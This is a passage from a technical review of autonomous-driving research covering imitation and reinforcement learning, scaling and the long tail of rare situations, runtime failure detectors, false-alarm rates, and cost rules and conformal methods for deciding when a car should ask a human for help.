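Increasing the number of training scenes from 10 to 10,000 cut these collisions by more than 90%, but the last fivefold increase brought no clear gain. The researchers suspect that most of the scenes contain little interaction between road users, so the policy rarely practises the hard cases. If so, choosing scenes better may help more than adding more of the same kind.

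### Combining imitation with reinforcement

Imitation and reinforcement have complementary strengths. Recordings show how people behave in common situations, including conventions that are hard to write into a reward. A reward still applies where there are few recordings. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined the two at Waymo by maximizing

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[log π(a|s)].

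The second term is larger when the policy π gives a high probability to the action a that the human took in situation s, and λ sets how much imitation counts. Since the policy learned ordinary driving from the recordings, the reward could be simple, with penalties only for coming within a metre of another vehicle or of the edge of the road.

The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, split into ten-second segments. To find hard segments, the team trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would collide or nearly collide in them. The team trained all the policies below on the hardest 10%. A policy fails if it collides or leaves the road, and its progress is the distance it covers compared with the human driver. Closed-loop imitation trains a policy to imitate human driving while it drives in the simulator.

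| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Combined | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest segments, the combined policy failed 38% less often than the best imitation policy. Across all segments, it did slightly worse, though the difference was within the variation between training runs. It also covered less distance, so part of its safety may come from driving more slowly. In a smaller experiment, a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without greatly increasing failures.

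The other road users in this test replayed their recorded movements. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures of the combined policy, and in 15 of them a replayed road user ran into the car after the car left its recorded path. A human driver might have braked, so the true advantage over imitation could be larger than the table shows. However, the hardest segments are not necessarily unfamiliar, since the training set contained many similarly difficult scenes from the same city.

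### Driving well without human data

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) took self-play much further. They used GIGAFLOW, a simulator developed at Apple, to train a policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving and no human data. Training took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The simulator had only eight maps, with 136 km of road in total, but it randomly stretched, skewed and mirrored them.

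A single network controlled up to 150 road users at once, from pedestrians to heavy trucks. Each had its own randomly chosen reward weights, so some drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few drove against traffic. The policy could not see the other road users' weights, so it had to cope with whatever they did. Training also skipped up to 80% of the recorded moments because the policy had little left to learn from them. This avoids a problem seen with imitation, where so much of the data is uneventful driving that the policy learns little from rare reactions.

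Without any further training, the policy beat the best specialised systems on CARLA and on two sets of scenarios built from recordings of real traffic. In one of these sets, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that it caused and could have avoided only five. It also learned to handle some unusual roads. In one test, closures forced three streams of traffic to merge into one without traffic lights. Early in training the policy could manage only the right turn, but by the end every car got through. When the researchers blocked the road 156 metres ahead, the car took another route. The imitation-trained models in Gerstenecker and colleagues' tests tended to keep following the lane at a blocked road.

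The policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents in its own simulator, where every road user ran the same policy with settings that put safety first. Because of those conditions, the figure is not comparable to the US average of about 829,000 km driven per police-reported crash.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not test the policy on a real road, and they left out most of perception. The policy receives the sizes, positions and speeds of other road users, along with lanes, stop lines and traffic lights. A police officer waving cars through a red light would appear in this input only as a small object standing in the junction.

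The method is also hard to reproduce. The Tartu project tried to reproduce it, and its policies scored about 30 out of 100 on a CARLA benchmark where GIGAFLOW's scored 93. The Tartu policies were a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's and had trained on at most 630 years of driving, compared with GIGAFLOW's 9,500. But some of their failures came from the reward design or from differences between simulators, which more training alone would not correct.

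### The case that scale removes the need to ask

Larger datasets have so far brought steady improvement. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) trained models of different sizes on up to 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The models' error in predicting what road users would do next fell as a power law of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the error by about the same proportion. Closed-loop driving in simulation also improved. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) also found that larger models did better on a public Waymo dataset when they had enough data. Both datasets are small compared with what a fleet can now collect. The 447,000 hours cover 5.6 million miles, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver.

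Simulated experience is even cheaper, at less than $5 per million km for GIGAFLOW, so its entire training run would have cost under $8,000. Its main limitation is that the policy receives boxes instead of camera images. World models could change that by generating what the car's sensors would record next, given the car's actions. Developers could use one to put a police officer into thousands of recorded junctions, with different gestures, weather and traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues propose combining self-play with such simulated camera images, and expect this to become feasible within years.

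Driving models that reason in language may need fewer examples of each rare scene, because text and images from outside driving may teach them, for example, what deep water does to a car even if they have never seen a flooded underpass. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a model from NVIDIA, is designed for rare scenes and links written reasoning to the path it plans. Its developers used people and software to label examples of this reasoning, added reinforcement learning, and tested the model in a vehicle.

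These developments are a strong argument that a policy does not have to be trained on every kind of situation if it learns enough about how roads, objects and people behave. If failures keep falling with scale, asking a human will eventually cause more trouble, through delays and cars stopped in awkward places, than it prevents.

Each part of the argument has a weakness. Under a power law, more data reduces failures steadily, but the amount needed can be very large. If ten times the data halved failures, for example, cutting them to a tenth would take about 2,000 times the data. A world model has to generate the right scenes, with people who behave realistically, or it will reproduce the simulator gap despite its better images. Written reasoning can also be wrong, as when SimLingo described cars that were not there.

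### The long tail

The main objection is that rare situations are too numerous for any dataset to cover. The following example shows how this could be true even for a very large fleet. Suppose there are four groups of rare situations:

- 10 types that each occur once every 10 million miles
- 100 types that each occur once every 100 million miles
- 1,000 types that each occur once every billion miles
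- 10,000 types that each occur once every 10 billion miles

Each of the four groups produces one encounter per million miles, so the fleet meets four rare situations per million miles. If a type occurs at random, on average λ times per million miles, the chance that the fleet has not met it after M million miles is e^(−λM). Adding up λe^(−λM) over all the types gives the rate at which the fleet meets types it has never seen. The table compares this long tail with a shorter one that has only the first two groups.

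| Miles already driven | Unseen types met per million miles, short tail | Unseen types met per million miles, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.27 | 3.26 |
| 100 million | 0.37 | 2.26 |
| 200 million | 0.14 | 1.93 |
| 1 billion | 0.00005 | 1.27 |
| 10 billion | almost 0 | 0.37 |

After a billion miles, the fleet has met practically every type of situation if the tail is short, but if the tail is long, it still meets a new type more than once per million miles. Each tenfold increase in driving lowers that rate by only about one per million miles. In the long-tail case, a fleet that drives a million miles a day would meet a new type almost every day.

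The numbers in the table are invented, and nobody knows how long the real tail is, though some indirect evidence suggests it is long. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for the same computing budget, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model. They suspect this is partly because a driving model needs more data to learn the less common kinds of driving. One encounter may also not be enough to learn from, in which case the table is too optimistic.

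The strongest reply is that a policy won't necessarily fail in a situation it hasn't seen. A policy that has never encountered a sofa on the road may still steer around it as it would any other obstacle. If the fleet in the long-tail example has driven 200 million miles and mishandles 10% of unseen situations, it has one such failure every 5 million miles. At 1%, it has one every 52 million. US drivers have a police-reported crash about every 515,000 miles, so either fleet could be safer than human drivers on average without ever asking for help. The argument for asking is then strongest where a failure would be severe or the car would otherwise get stuck. Policies can also fail in familiar situations. In 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, even though road closures are not rare.

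A developer could decide between the two views by measuring how often policies mishandle types of situation missing from their training data, and how quickly that share falls as training grows. It could train several policies on increasing amounts of data, collect situations of new types that its fleet met afterwards, recreate them in simulation, and let each policy drive through them without human help. Average error on held-out driving doesn't measure this, because ordinary scenes dominate the average. Cornelisse and colleagues' 200 hard scenes are a closer test, but they come from the same dataset as the training scenes and test difficult interactions rather than new types of situation.

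Scale would make asking for help unnecessary if the share of unfamiliar situations the car mishandles kept falling until the remaining failures were rarer than those caused by asking. If that share levelled off while ordinary driving continued to improve, more data of the same kind would not be enough, and the car would still need a way to recognise unfamiliar situations.

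## Detecting a situation the policy cannot handle

A driving policy returns a path for any scene, so a car that asks for help needs a separate signal that the path may be bad. Software called a runtime monitor, or detector, provides this signal by computing a score as the car drives and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score may measure how unusual the input is, how uncertain the model is, or how likely the car is to fail. These are often correlated, but a detector that measures one well can measure another poorly.

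### Unusual inputs, uncertain models and impending failures

Suppose a robotaxi passes a parade float shaped like a giant swan in the next lane. The training data contain nothing like it, so the input is very unusual. But the car only has to stay in its lane, which the policy does well, so an alarm would be a mistake.

Suppose the car's route leaves the freeway by a ramp that a work crew closed this morning with two cones and a small sign. The camera images look almost the same as thousands of training images in which drivers took that kind of ramp, so the policy steers the car into the closed ramp with high confidence. A detector of unusual inputs will probably not raise an alarm, even though one is badly needed.

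A model's uncertainty can be of two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, or from information missing from the scene. If the car ahead reaches a fork without signalling, even a perfect model could only give each branch a probability. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and it is the kind that suggests an unfamiliar scene. A single network's output does not separate the two. An even split between two paths may mean that human drivers are evenly divided, or that the network had no relevant training data.

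Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, put the difference between unusual inputs and errors formally. If f(x) is a network's answer to input x and Ω(x) is the right answer, the network's scope is the set

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

An ideal monitor rejects exactly the inputs the policy cannot handle. This set of inputs changes whenever engineers retrain the network, whereas the training distribution depends only on the data.

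The researchers then simulated a perfect OOD detector for image classifiers, using two networks and 27 collections of unusual images. When the unusual images showed types of objects that the network had no label for, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also misclassified some familiar objects. When the unusual images were ordinary ones with altered brightness or blur, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. At one brightness level, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so if the detector rejected all of those images, it would reject correct answers four times out of five.

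In driving, whether something is a failure also depends on what the car does. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stop sign printed on a billboard, where driving on is correct and braking hard is a failure. If a fire hose full of water lies across the lane, the car should stop, and driving on is the failure. A score that depends on the scene alone cannot distinguish the correct action from the failure in either case.

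### Scores for unusual inputs

A density score measures how rare a scene is compared with the training data.

1. Engineers run a network over the training data and record its internal features φ(x), a list of numbers that summarises each scene.
2. They fit a probability distribution p to these features.
3. On the road, the detector computes s(x) = −log p(φ(x)), which is high for rare scenes.

If p is a single bell curve with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the score rises with the squared Mahalanobis distance, (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ). This measures how far the scene is from the average scene, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies.

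A reconstruction score measures how badly a network rebuilds an image after compressing it. It is the squared difference ‖x − x̂‖² between the original image x and the rebuilt image x̂. A network trained on ordinary roads tends to rebuild unfamiliar objects badly, which raises the score. The giant swan would probably produce a high score because it fills much of the image, while the two cones would barely change the score because they cover few pixels.

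*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested density scores on VAD, a published end-to-end planner, using recorded driving. A frame counted as a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's over the next three seconds, or hit a road user that the human avoided. About 31% of the 5,119 frames were failures.

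The measure for each detector was its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Density scores reached only 0.50 with features from the front camera and 0.53 with features from the planner's view from above. The recordings probably contained few unfamiliar scenes, so most failures happened in ordinary ones.

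Density scores did better on a different network, which maps the lanes around the car. They reached 0.64 to 0.73 there, so rare scenes do sometimes cause errors. A density score may also be more useful after a large shift, such as the first snowfall for a fleet trained in the desert, than for ranking scenes within one familiar city.

### Ensembles and robust imitative planning

An ensemble is a common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Engineers train several copies of a network from different random starting points, often on different random samples of the data. The copies tend to agree in familiar scenes because they have all learned from similar examples. Their outputs are less constrained by the training data when a scene is unfamiliar, so the amount they disagree can serve as the score.

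In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), Filos, Tigas and colleagues applied this idea to driving. Each network in their ensemble is an imitative model, which gives any path y in a scene x a probability density q(y | x; θₖ), where θₖ stands for the weights of network k. The density is high if the expert would be likely to drive that path. The uncertainty score is the variance of the path's log-likelihood across the ensemble:

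u(y) = Varₖ[log q(y | x; θₖ)].

Their method, robust imitative planning (RIP), also uses the ensemble to choose the path. The worst-case planner finds each path's lowest log-likelihood from any network, then picks the path for which this lowest value is highest:

y* = arg max_y minₖ log q(y | x; θₖ).

Another version uses the average log-likelihood instead of the lowest. Both can add a term that favours paths ending near the car's goal.

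The invented numbers below show how this works at a roundabout, for an ensemble that has never encountered one.

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst case | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the island | −1 | −12 | −8 | −7 | −12 | 20.7 |
| Around it, against the traffic | −10 | −1 | −10 | −7 | −10 | 18.0 |
| Around it, with the traffic | −3 | −4 | −5 | −4 | −5 | 0.7 |

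Network 1 alone would take the car across the island, and network 2 alone would take it against the traffic. The worst-case and average planners both choose the safe path. Neither needs to ask for help, because the networks largely agree about that path. An alarm is most justified when even the best path has a high variance.

CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator, was built to test the method. All the policies learned from demonstrations in one simulated town. They then drove routes with hills, roundabouts and turns that were not at right angles, none of which appeared in training. The table shows the share of runs in which the car reached its destination without an infraction.

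| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single imitative model | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Ensemble, best case | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| Ensemble, average | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Ensemble, worst case | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

The best-case planner scores each path by the highest rating any network gives it, so one overconfident network can mislead it. Having several networks did not help this planner at roundabouts, which suggests that the gain came from using the ensemble cautiously. The worst-case planner still failed in 58% of the roundabout runs. There were only 50 such runs per planner, ten on each of five routes.

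These success rates measure how well the planners cope with new roads. To test the uncertainty score as a warning, Filos and colleagues collected 50 crashes for each method and recorded the score four seconds before each one. They found that the ensemble's variance was useful for detecting the coming crash, but the single model's measure, the negative log-likelihood of its path, was not. Crash data like this can be used to estimate how often a warning comes before a crash, but not how often the alarm would sound during hours of uneventful driving.

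The adaptive version, AdaRIP, asks for help and learns from the answer.

1. The planner finds its best path y* and computes the variance u(y*).
2. If the variance is no higher than a threshold τ, the car follows the path.
3. If it is higher, the system queries an expert, and the car follows the expert's path instead.
4. The system stores the scene with the expert's path and updates the networks, so that they should disagree less in similar scenes.

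On the hardest CARNOVEL tasks, the success rate rose as the expert supplied more demonstrations. Filos and colleagues present the method as a way to ask a human driver, but the expert in their experiments was CARLA's rule-based autopilot, which answered at once. A person would need time to look up and understand the traffic. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn from help in scenes where its networks disagree, but not that a person could provide that help in time. The researchers also note that the method needs many examples and that the networks can forget older skills as they learn new ones.

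### Why a whole ensemble can be confidently wrong

Disagreement between networks reveals only the errors that they do not share. Suppose that network k gives the answer

fₖ(x) = f*(x) + b(x) + eₖ(x),

where f*(x) is the right answer, b(x) is an error common to the whole ensemble, and eₖ(x) is that network's own deviation. The first two terms are the same for every network, so they do not affect the variance across the ensemble. The common error b(x) can be arbitrarily large without raising the score.

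At the closed ramp, the right answer might be to stay in the lane, moving 0 metres sideways. Five networks plan to move 3.4, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 3.6 metres to the right, onto the ramp. Their answers have a standard deviation of about 6 centimetres, but all are wrong by about 3.5 metres. Using a hundred networks trained in the same way would give a more precise estimate of this spread but would not reveal the error.

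Ensemble members are likely to make the same errors because they usually share training data, design and objective. If cones always accompanied lane changes in the recordings, as they seem to have done for PlanT 2.0, every member can learn to rely on cones. Training each member on a different random sample doesn't help with a type of scene missing from the whole dataset.

The copies may also share their perception. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) built five-member ensembles for two planners, UniAD and VAD. To save computing time, they retrained only the later parts of each planner, so all five members received the same detected objects. If the shared earlier parts miss a bus, the members can easily agree on a path through it. Across the four planners in the study, 11% to 21% of predicted collisions involved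 an object that the planner had not detected.

The variance of the ensemble's planned endpoints was a weak predictor of collisions, with an AUROC of 0.60 for UniAD and 0.63 for VAD. Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less computation and runs one network several times with random parts switched off, reached 0.64 on UniAD. Networks' plans can differ in ways that do not affect safety, such as how fast to drive on an empty road. UniAD's ensemble did much better, at 0.82, when each member checked its own path for collisions and the score was the share of members that found one.

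Adding different sensors, separately collected data or a hand-written checker would reduce the chance of shared errors more than adding copies of the same network. But if all the data come from before the ramp closed, and the map still shows it as open, even quite different systems could make the same mistake.

### Predictors trained on failures

Instead of measuring novelty or disagreement, engineers can train a second network to predict failure directly. They label each recorded moment z = 1 if a failure followed within the next few seconds and z = 0 otherwise. The predictor g receives the scene x and the planned path y, and training minimizes

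−[z log g(x, y) + (1 − z) log(1 − g(x, y))].

On the road, the score is g(x, y), the estimated probability of failure. A good predictor would give the parade float a low score, because odd vehicles in the next lane rarely lead to failures. It would give the ramp a high score only if it had learned from similar mistakes.

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool developed an early version that did not need any crashes, in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018). They compared a driving model's outputs with what human drivers did in the same recordings, and treated large differences as failures. They wanted to warn the person in the car early about difficult scenes. Christopher Kuhn and colleagues later used the vehicle's state and the number of objects around it to predict disengagements, when automated driving ends and a person takes over.

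Real failures are scarce. *DRARL* (2025) notes that disengagements are usually too rare to make a large dataset. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) warns that a predictor trained on raw sensor data and a handful of failures will overfit, memorising details of those few cases. The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because new failures become rarer and old ones may no longer be typical.

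Xiong and colleagues avoided this shortage by looking for collisions in planned paths rather than in real driving. They ran a planner on recorded driving and checked whether its path came within a metre of where another road user actually went, which happened in about 8% of frames. They trained a small network on the planner's internal features and the predicted gaps between the car and each road user. This monitor reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.91 on all four planners, while ensemble variance scored far lower.

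They also made a simulated car brake to a stop whenever the monitor raised an alarm. In a set of dangerous scenarios, this cut UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. The car almost never hit stationary objects, but it still collided in 55.6% of the runs in which a vehicle came at it head-on. Because every scenario was dangerous, the test could not measure the harm from unnecessary braking.

A monitor can also use fixed rules. The monitor in *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) predicts how the car and nearby road users will move over the next three seconds, then checks whether their outlines will overlap. It also checks whether the car is about to run a stop signal or has stopped for no valid reason. When it finds enough evidence of a hazard over several frames, a rule-based driver takes control. In simulation, this raised the UniAD planner's success rate on short routes from 14%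 to 40%, and across three planners it prevented 64% of violations.

Wang and colleagues report an F₃ score of 0.899 for the takeover decisions. This score combines recall R, the share of violations that a takeover preceded, with precision P, the share of takeovers that were necessary:

F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R).

The F₃ formula gives much more weight to recall than to precision. A monitor with a recall of 95% and a precision of only 61% would also score about 0.9, so a monitor with a high F₃ score can still cause many unnecessary takeovers.

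A failure detector can also score well by recognising the type of manoeuvre instead of the failure. Advani and colleagues trained a predictor to detect when VAD's planned heading differed from the human driver's by more than 10 degrees. The navigation command alone, such as "turn left", gave an AUROC of 0.80, because heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On strongly curved paths, every predictor they tried performed close to chance. A car with such a detector might ask for help at every sharp turn, including those it would handle correctly.

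### Checking a scene with a vision-language model

Some scenes are odd because familiar objects appear in the wrong context, such as working traffic lights on the back of a truck. Researchers call these semantic anomalies. A vision-language model may recognise them from its general knowledge of trucks and traffic lights. It could also read the sign at the closed ramp, even if no driving recording contains a similar sign.

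The simplest approach is to show the model an image and ask whether anything is wrong. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) describes plain prompting as unreliable and proposes structured reasoning instead. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues, 2025) compares features from parts of the current image with a database of scenes in which the system drives safely, so it doesn't need written answers. On simulated anomalies, the best version performed about as well as the language model GPT-4o and located the odd object in the image. But a method based on similarity to safe scenes may still flag harmless but unusual objects, such as a parade float.

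Adejumo and colleagues check the car's action as well as the scene.

1. The model watches a short piece of video that ends 2.5 seconds before the end of the clip, so that it can't see how the car finally reacts.
2. It chooses what a careful driver should do next: continue, slow down, stop or wait.
3. The monitor compares this expected action ê with a simple description c(a) of how the car actually moved.

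The monitor flags an anomaly (ŷ = 1) if c(a) is not in M(ê), the set of movements compatible with the expected action. For example, if the expected action is to stop, stopping and waiting are compatible but slowing down is not. The monitor treats "continue" and "slow down" as interchangeable, so it can't detect when the car should have slowed down but didn't.

The researchers tested the monitor on 235 computer-generated clips, 110 showing wrong actions and 125 showing correct ones. It caught 77% of the wrong actions, compared with 54% for a model that judged the whole video in one step. A slightly different version of the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture of a stop sign, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard. Half of that version's errors came from scenes with a road mural.

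The monitor evaluates an action after the car has taken it, and its median response time was 47 seconds on a data-centre processor. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 650 metres in that time. Such a monitor could be used to review recordings for later training, but it could not prompt a request for help on the road. Comparing the expected action with the planned path would allow an earlier warning if the model were much faster.

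Compression can partly solve the speed problem. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) compressed a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters until it answered in about half a second, roughly 50 times faster than before. That was fast enough to check the scene once or twice a second while another system drove. However, one compression format cut the detection rate to 10.6%, so engineers have to test the compressed model even if the original worked well.

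### What recent detectors achieve

The table gives results from 2025 and 2026 where researchers measured both detections and false alarms. Each detector has a different target, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Detector | What it should detect | Detection rate | False alarms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, high threshold | Planned path within 1 metre of a road user | 34–54% | One every 2 minutes | Looks 3 seconds ahead |
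| Same monitor, low threshold | Same | 71–84% | One every 30 seconds | Looks 3 seconds ahead |
| Adejumo and colleagues | Wrong action in an odd scene | 77% | 12% of correct actions | Answers after about 47 seconds |

The monitor in Xiong and colleagues' test raised too many false alarms to be usable for calling a person. The test included only 50 minutes of driving, far too little to measure a more practical rate, such as one false alarm an hour. The planners were also poor by commercial standards, since their paths led to a new predicted collision every 26 to 45 seconds.

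*BATON* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) used a stricter limit on false alarms and data from real roads. The benchmark contains 162 hours of driving by 150 people in cars with Level 2 assistance, including 1,793 moments when assisted driving ended and the driver took over. At one false alarm an hour, the best detector caught 28% of these takeovers, with a median warning of three seconds. But the detector could register the driver's own braking and steering, so it was often detecting a takeover that had already begun.

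When the researchers hid these inputs and stopped the recording at least a second before the driver acted, the detection rate fell to 2% or less. Video of the road and the driver did not help much. A takeover also does not always mean the policy failed, since drivers may take over for reasons the car's sensors cannot detect. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well a detector could predict the policy's own mistakes, but it shows that records of human takeovers are hard to use as training data.

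Detectors for other kinds of robot are not clearly better. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a detector that monitors robot arms and keeps learning after deployment. On one set of long tasks, it raised an early alarm in 48% of failed attempts, with an early false-alarm rate of 7.3%. A version that stopped learning caught 39%. An alarm counted as early if it came before the robot's fastest completion time for the task, so even an early alarm may be too late to prevent the failure.

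### False alarms when danger is rare

Suppose that 1 scene in 10,000 is dangerous for the policy, and that a detector catches 95% of dangerous scenes and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 scenes, it can expect

- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 correct alarms
- 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms.

This makes about 101 alarms for roughly one real case. In general, if p is the share of dangerous scenes, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is correct is

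dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose a car meets a new scene every ten seconds and a dangerous one about every 28 hours. If its detector catches 95% of the dangerous scenes but also raises a false alarm every 17 minutes, only about 0.9% of its alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 safe scenes.

This problem is hard to see in many tests because they contain about as many dangerous examples as harmless ones. In Adejumo and colleagues' test, 85 of the 100 alarms were correct. If only 1 scene in 10,000 were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, about 1 alarm in 1,550 would be correct. This is probably too pessimistic for normal driving, because the harmless clips in their test were deliberately odd. Even so, a high score on a balanced test is a poor guide to how often a car would ask for help needlessly.

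One possible solution is to require two detectors to agree. If their errors were independent, two copies of the detector in the example would catch 90% of dangerous scenes and raise false alarms in 0.01% of harmless ones, or about one false alarm for each correct one. In practice, the same reflection or odd shadow may trigger both detectors, and both may miss the closed ramp.

Another option is to wait until an alarm has lasted for several frames, as ARGUS does. This removes brief errors but uses up part of the warning time. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 28 metres during a one-second wait, and a detector that predicts only three seconds ahead loses a third of its warning time.

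## Deciding when to ask

A detector only produces a score, so the system also needs a rule for when to ask. Asking has a cost, because it takes up a person's time, delays the passengers and may hold up traffic. Let c be this cost, and let L be the loss if the car fails. Let p be the probability of a failure if the policy drives on, and q the probability of a failure if the car asks first. The expected costs are

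- pL for driving on
- c + qL for asking.

Asking is better when (p − q)L > c, which is the same as

p > q + c/L.

Suppose a failure is as bad as 100,000 requests (L = 100,000 and c = 1) and q = 0.00001. The car should then ask whenever p is above 0.00001 + 1/100,000 = 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 scenes.

The threshold also depends on how safe it is to ask. If the car has to stop in a freeway lane to wait for an answer, q might be 0.001, which raises the threshold to 0.00101. If asking is at least as dangerous as driving on, the car should not ask, however cheap the request is.

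### Probabilities too small to check

A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match how often failures occur. Among scenes that it gives a failure probability of 0.00002, about 1 in 50,000 should end in failure. Checking this takes a lot of driving. Even if the true probability is 0.00002, there is a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 150,000 such scenes. If only one scene in a thousand gets a probability near 0.00002, engineers need 150 million scenes to find that many. At one scene every ten seconds, this is about 417,000 hours of driving, nearly as much as the 447,000 hours in Waymo's scaling study. Updating the policy can change when it fails, so engineers may have to start counting again.

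The detector tests in the previous section were far smaller. They can show that a detector ranks dangerous scenes above harmless ones, but not whether a low score means a risk of 0.00002 or 0.002.

A detector with poorly calibrated scores can still be useful if the probability of failure is above the threshold for asking when the detector raises an alarm and below it when it doesn't. In the earlier example, 1 scene in 10,000 is dangerous, and the detector catches 95% of dangerous scenes but also raises an alarm in 1% of harmless ones. If the policy always fails in dangerous scenes and never in harmless ones, the probability of failure is about 0.0094 after an alarm and 0.000005 without one. The threshold of 0.00002 lies between these, so the car should ask after every alarm, even though 99% of the alarms are false. But if a request costs 1,000 instead of 1, the threshold is 0.01001, and the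 car should not ask even after an alarm.

### Trading coverage for risk

Selective prediction is the study of models that may decline to answer. Its main tool is the risk-coverage curve. For each possible alarm threshold τ, engineers compute two numbers from the detector's scores s(x):

- coverage, P(s(x) ≤ τ), the share of scenes the car handles alone
- risk, P(failure | s(x) ≤ τ), the failure rate in those scenes.

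With a good detector, risk falls steeply as soon as the car reduces its coverage a little, whereas with a useless one risk stays flat, because the scenes it removes are no more dangerous than the rest.

The table shows an invented example with a million scenes, in which the policy would fail 100 times without help. The total costs use L = 100,000 and q = 0.00001, as before.

| Coverage | Requests | Failures in scenes handled alone | Total cost if c = 1 | Total cost if c = 100 |
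|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 10.0 million | 10.0 million |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0 million | 6.1 million |
| 99% | 10,000 | 20 | 2.0 million | 3.0 million |
| 95% | 50,000 | 8 | 0.9 million | 5.9 million |
| 90% | 100,000 | 5 | 0.7 million | 10.6 million |

If the penalty for each request is small, 90% coverage is the best of these options, although it means a request every 100 seconds, assuming one scene every ten seconds. If the penalty is 100 per request, the best option is 99% coverage, with a request about every 17 minutes. At that penalty, 90% coverage would have a higher total penalty than never asking.

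This approach needs enough recorded failures to draw the curve, but not a calibrated probability for each scene. The right-hand end of the curve matters most for a commercial fleet, but it may depend on a handful of failures. The curve also describes only the kind of driving that engineers measured.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold with a guarantee, whatever detector produced the scores. One version limits how many failures the detector misses.

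1. Engineers collect n scenes in which the policy failed and record the detector's score for each.
2. They choose an acceptable miss rate α and find the score in position α(n + 1), counting from the lowest.
3. On the road, the detector raises an alarm whenever the score reaches that value.

With 99 recorded failures and a miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If the next failure comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold and being missed.

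The guarantee does not limit false alarms. A detector that produces random scores can meet it by raising an alarm in about 95% of scenes. The guarantee is also an average over all failures. If closed ramps account for 3% of failures, the detector could miss all of them and still meet the 5% limit.

A related method limits how often the car drives on alone and fails. To guarantee a rate of at most 0.002%, it needs at least 49,999 calibration scenes, even if the car fails in none of them. Published applications tend to have much looser limits. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), which is about deciding whom to treat, set a limit of 2.5% on harm, 1,250 times as high. Treating everyone would have harmed 3.92%, while the two versions of the method kept harm to 2.5% and 2.1% and still treated more than 90% of cases.

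These guarantees can fail under distribution shift, because new failures are no longer equally likely to fall at each place in the ranking. Suppose that after a software update, half of all failures are of a new kind that always gets low scores. The detection rate could fall from 95% to about 48% at the same threshold. Engineers can give more weight to old scenes that resemble the new conditions, but they need to know how the distribution has changed, and weighting can't help with types of scene missing from the old data. They can also adjust the threshold after each miss, which can keep the long-run miss rate near its target, but the system has to fail before it adjusts.

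### Asking selectively during training

In DAgger, an expert labels every state the policy reaches. Several later methods query the expert in only some states. Their aim differs from that of the cost rule, because an answer during training improves the policy as well as preventing a failure. Asking can therefore be worthwhile even in a harmless scene, if the policy learns from the answer.

#### SafeDAgger

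Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a second network to predict when the driving policy would disagree with the expert. This safety policy uses the driving network's internal features, and hands control to the expert when it predicts that

(policy's steering − expert's steering)² > 0.0025.

Steering runs from −1 to 1, so the limit is a difference of 0.05. The prediction lets the system decide without consulting the expert first.

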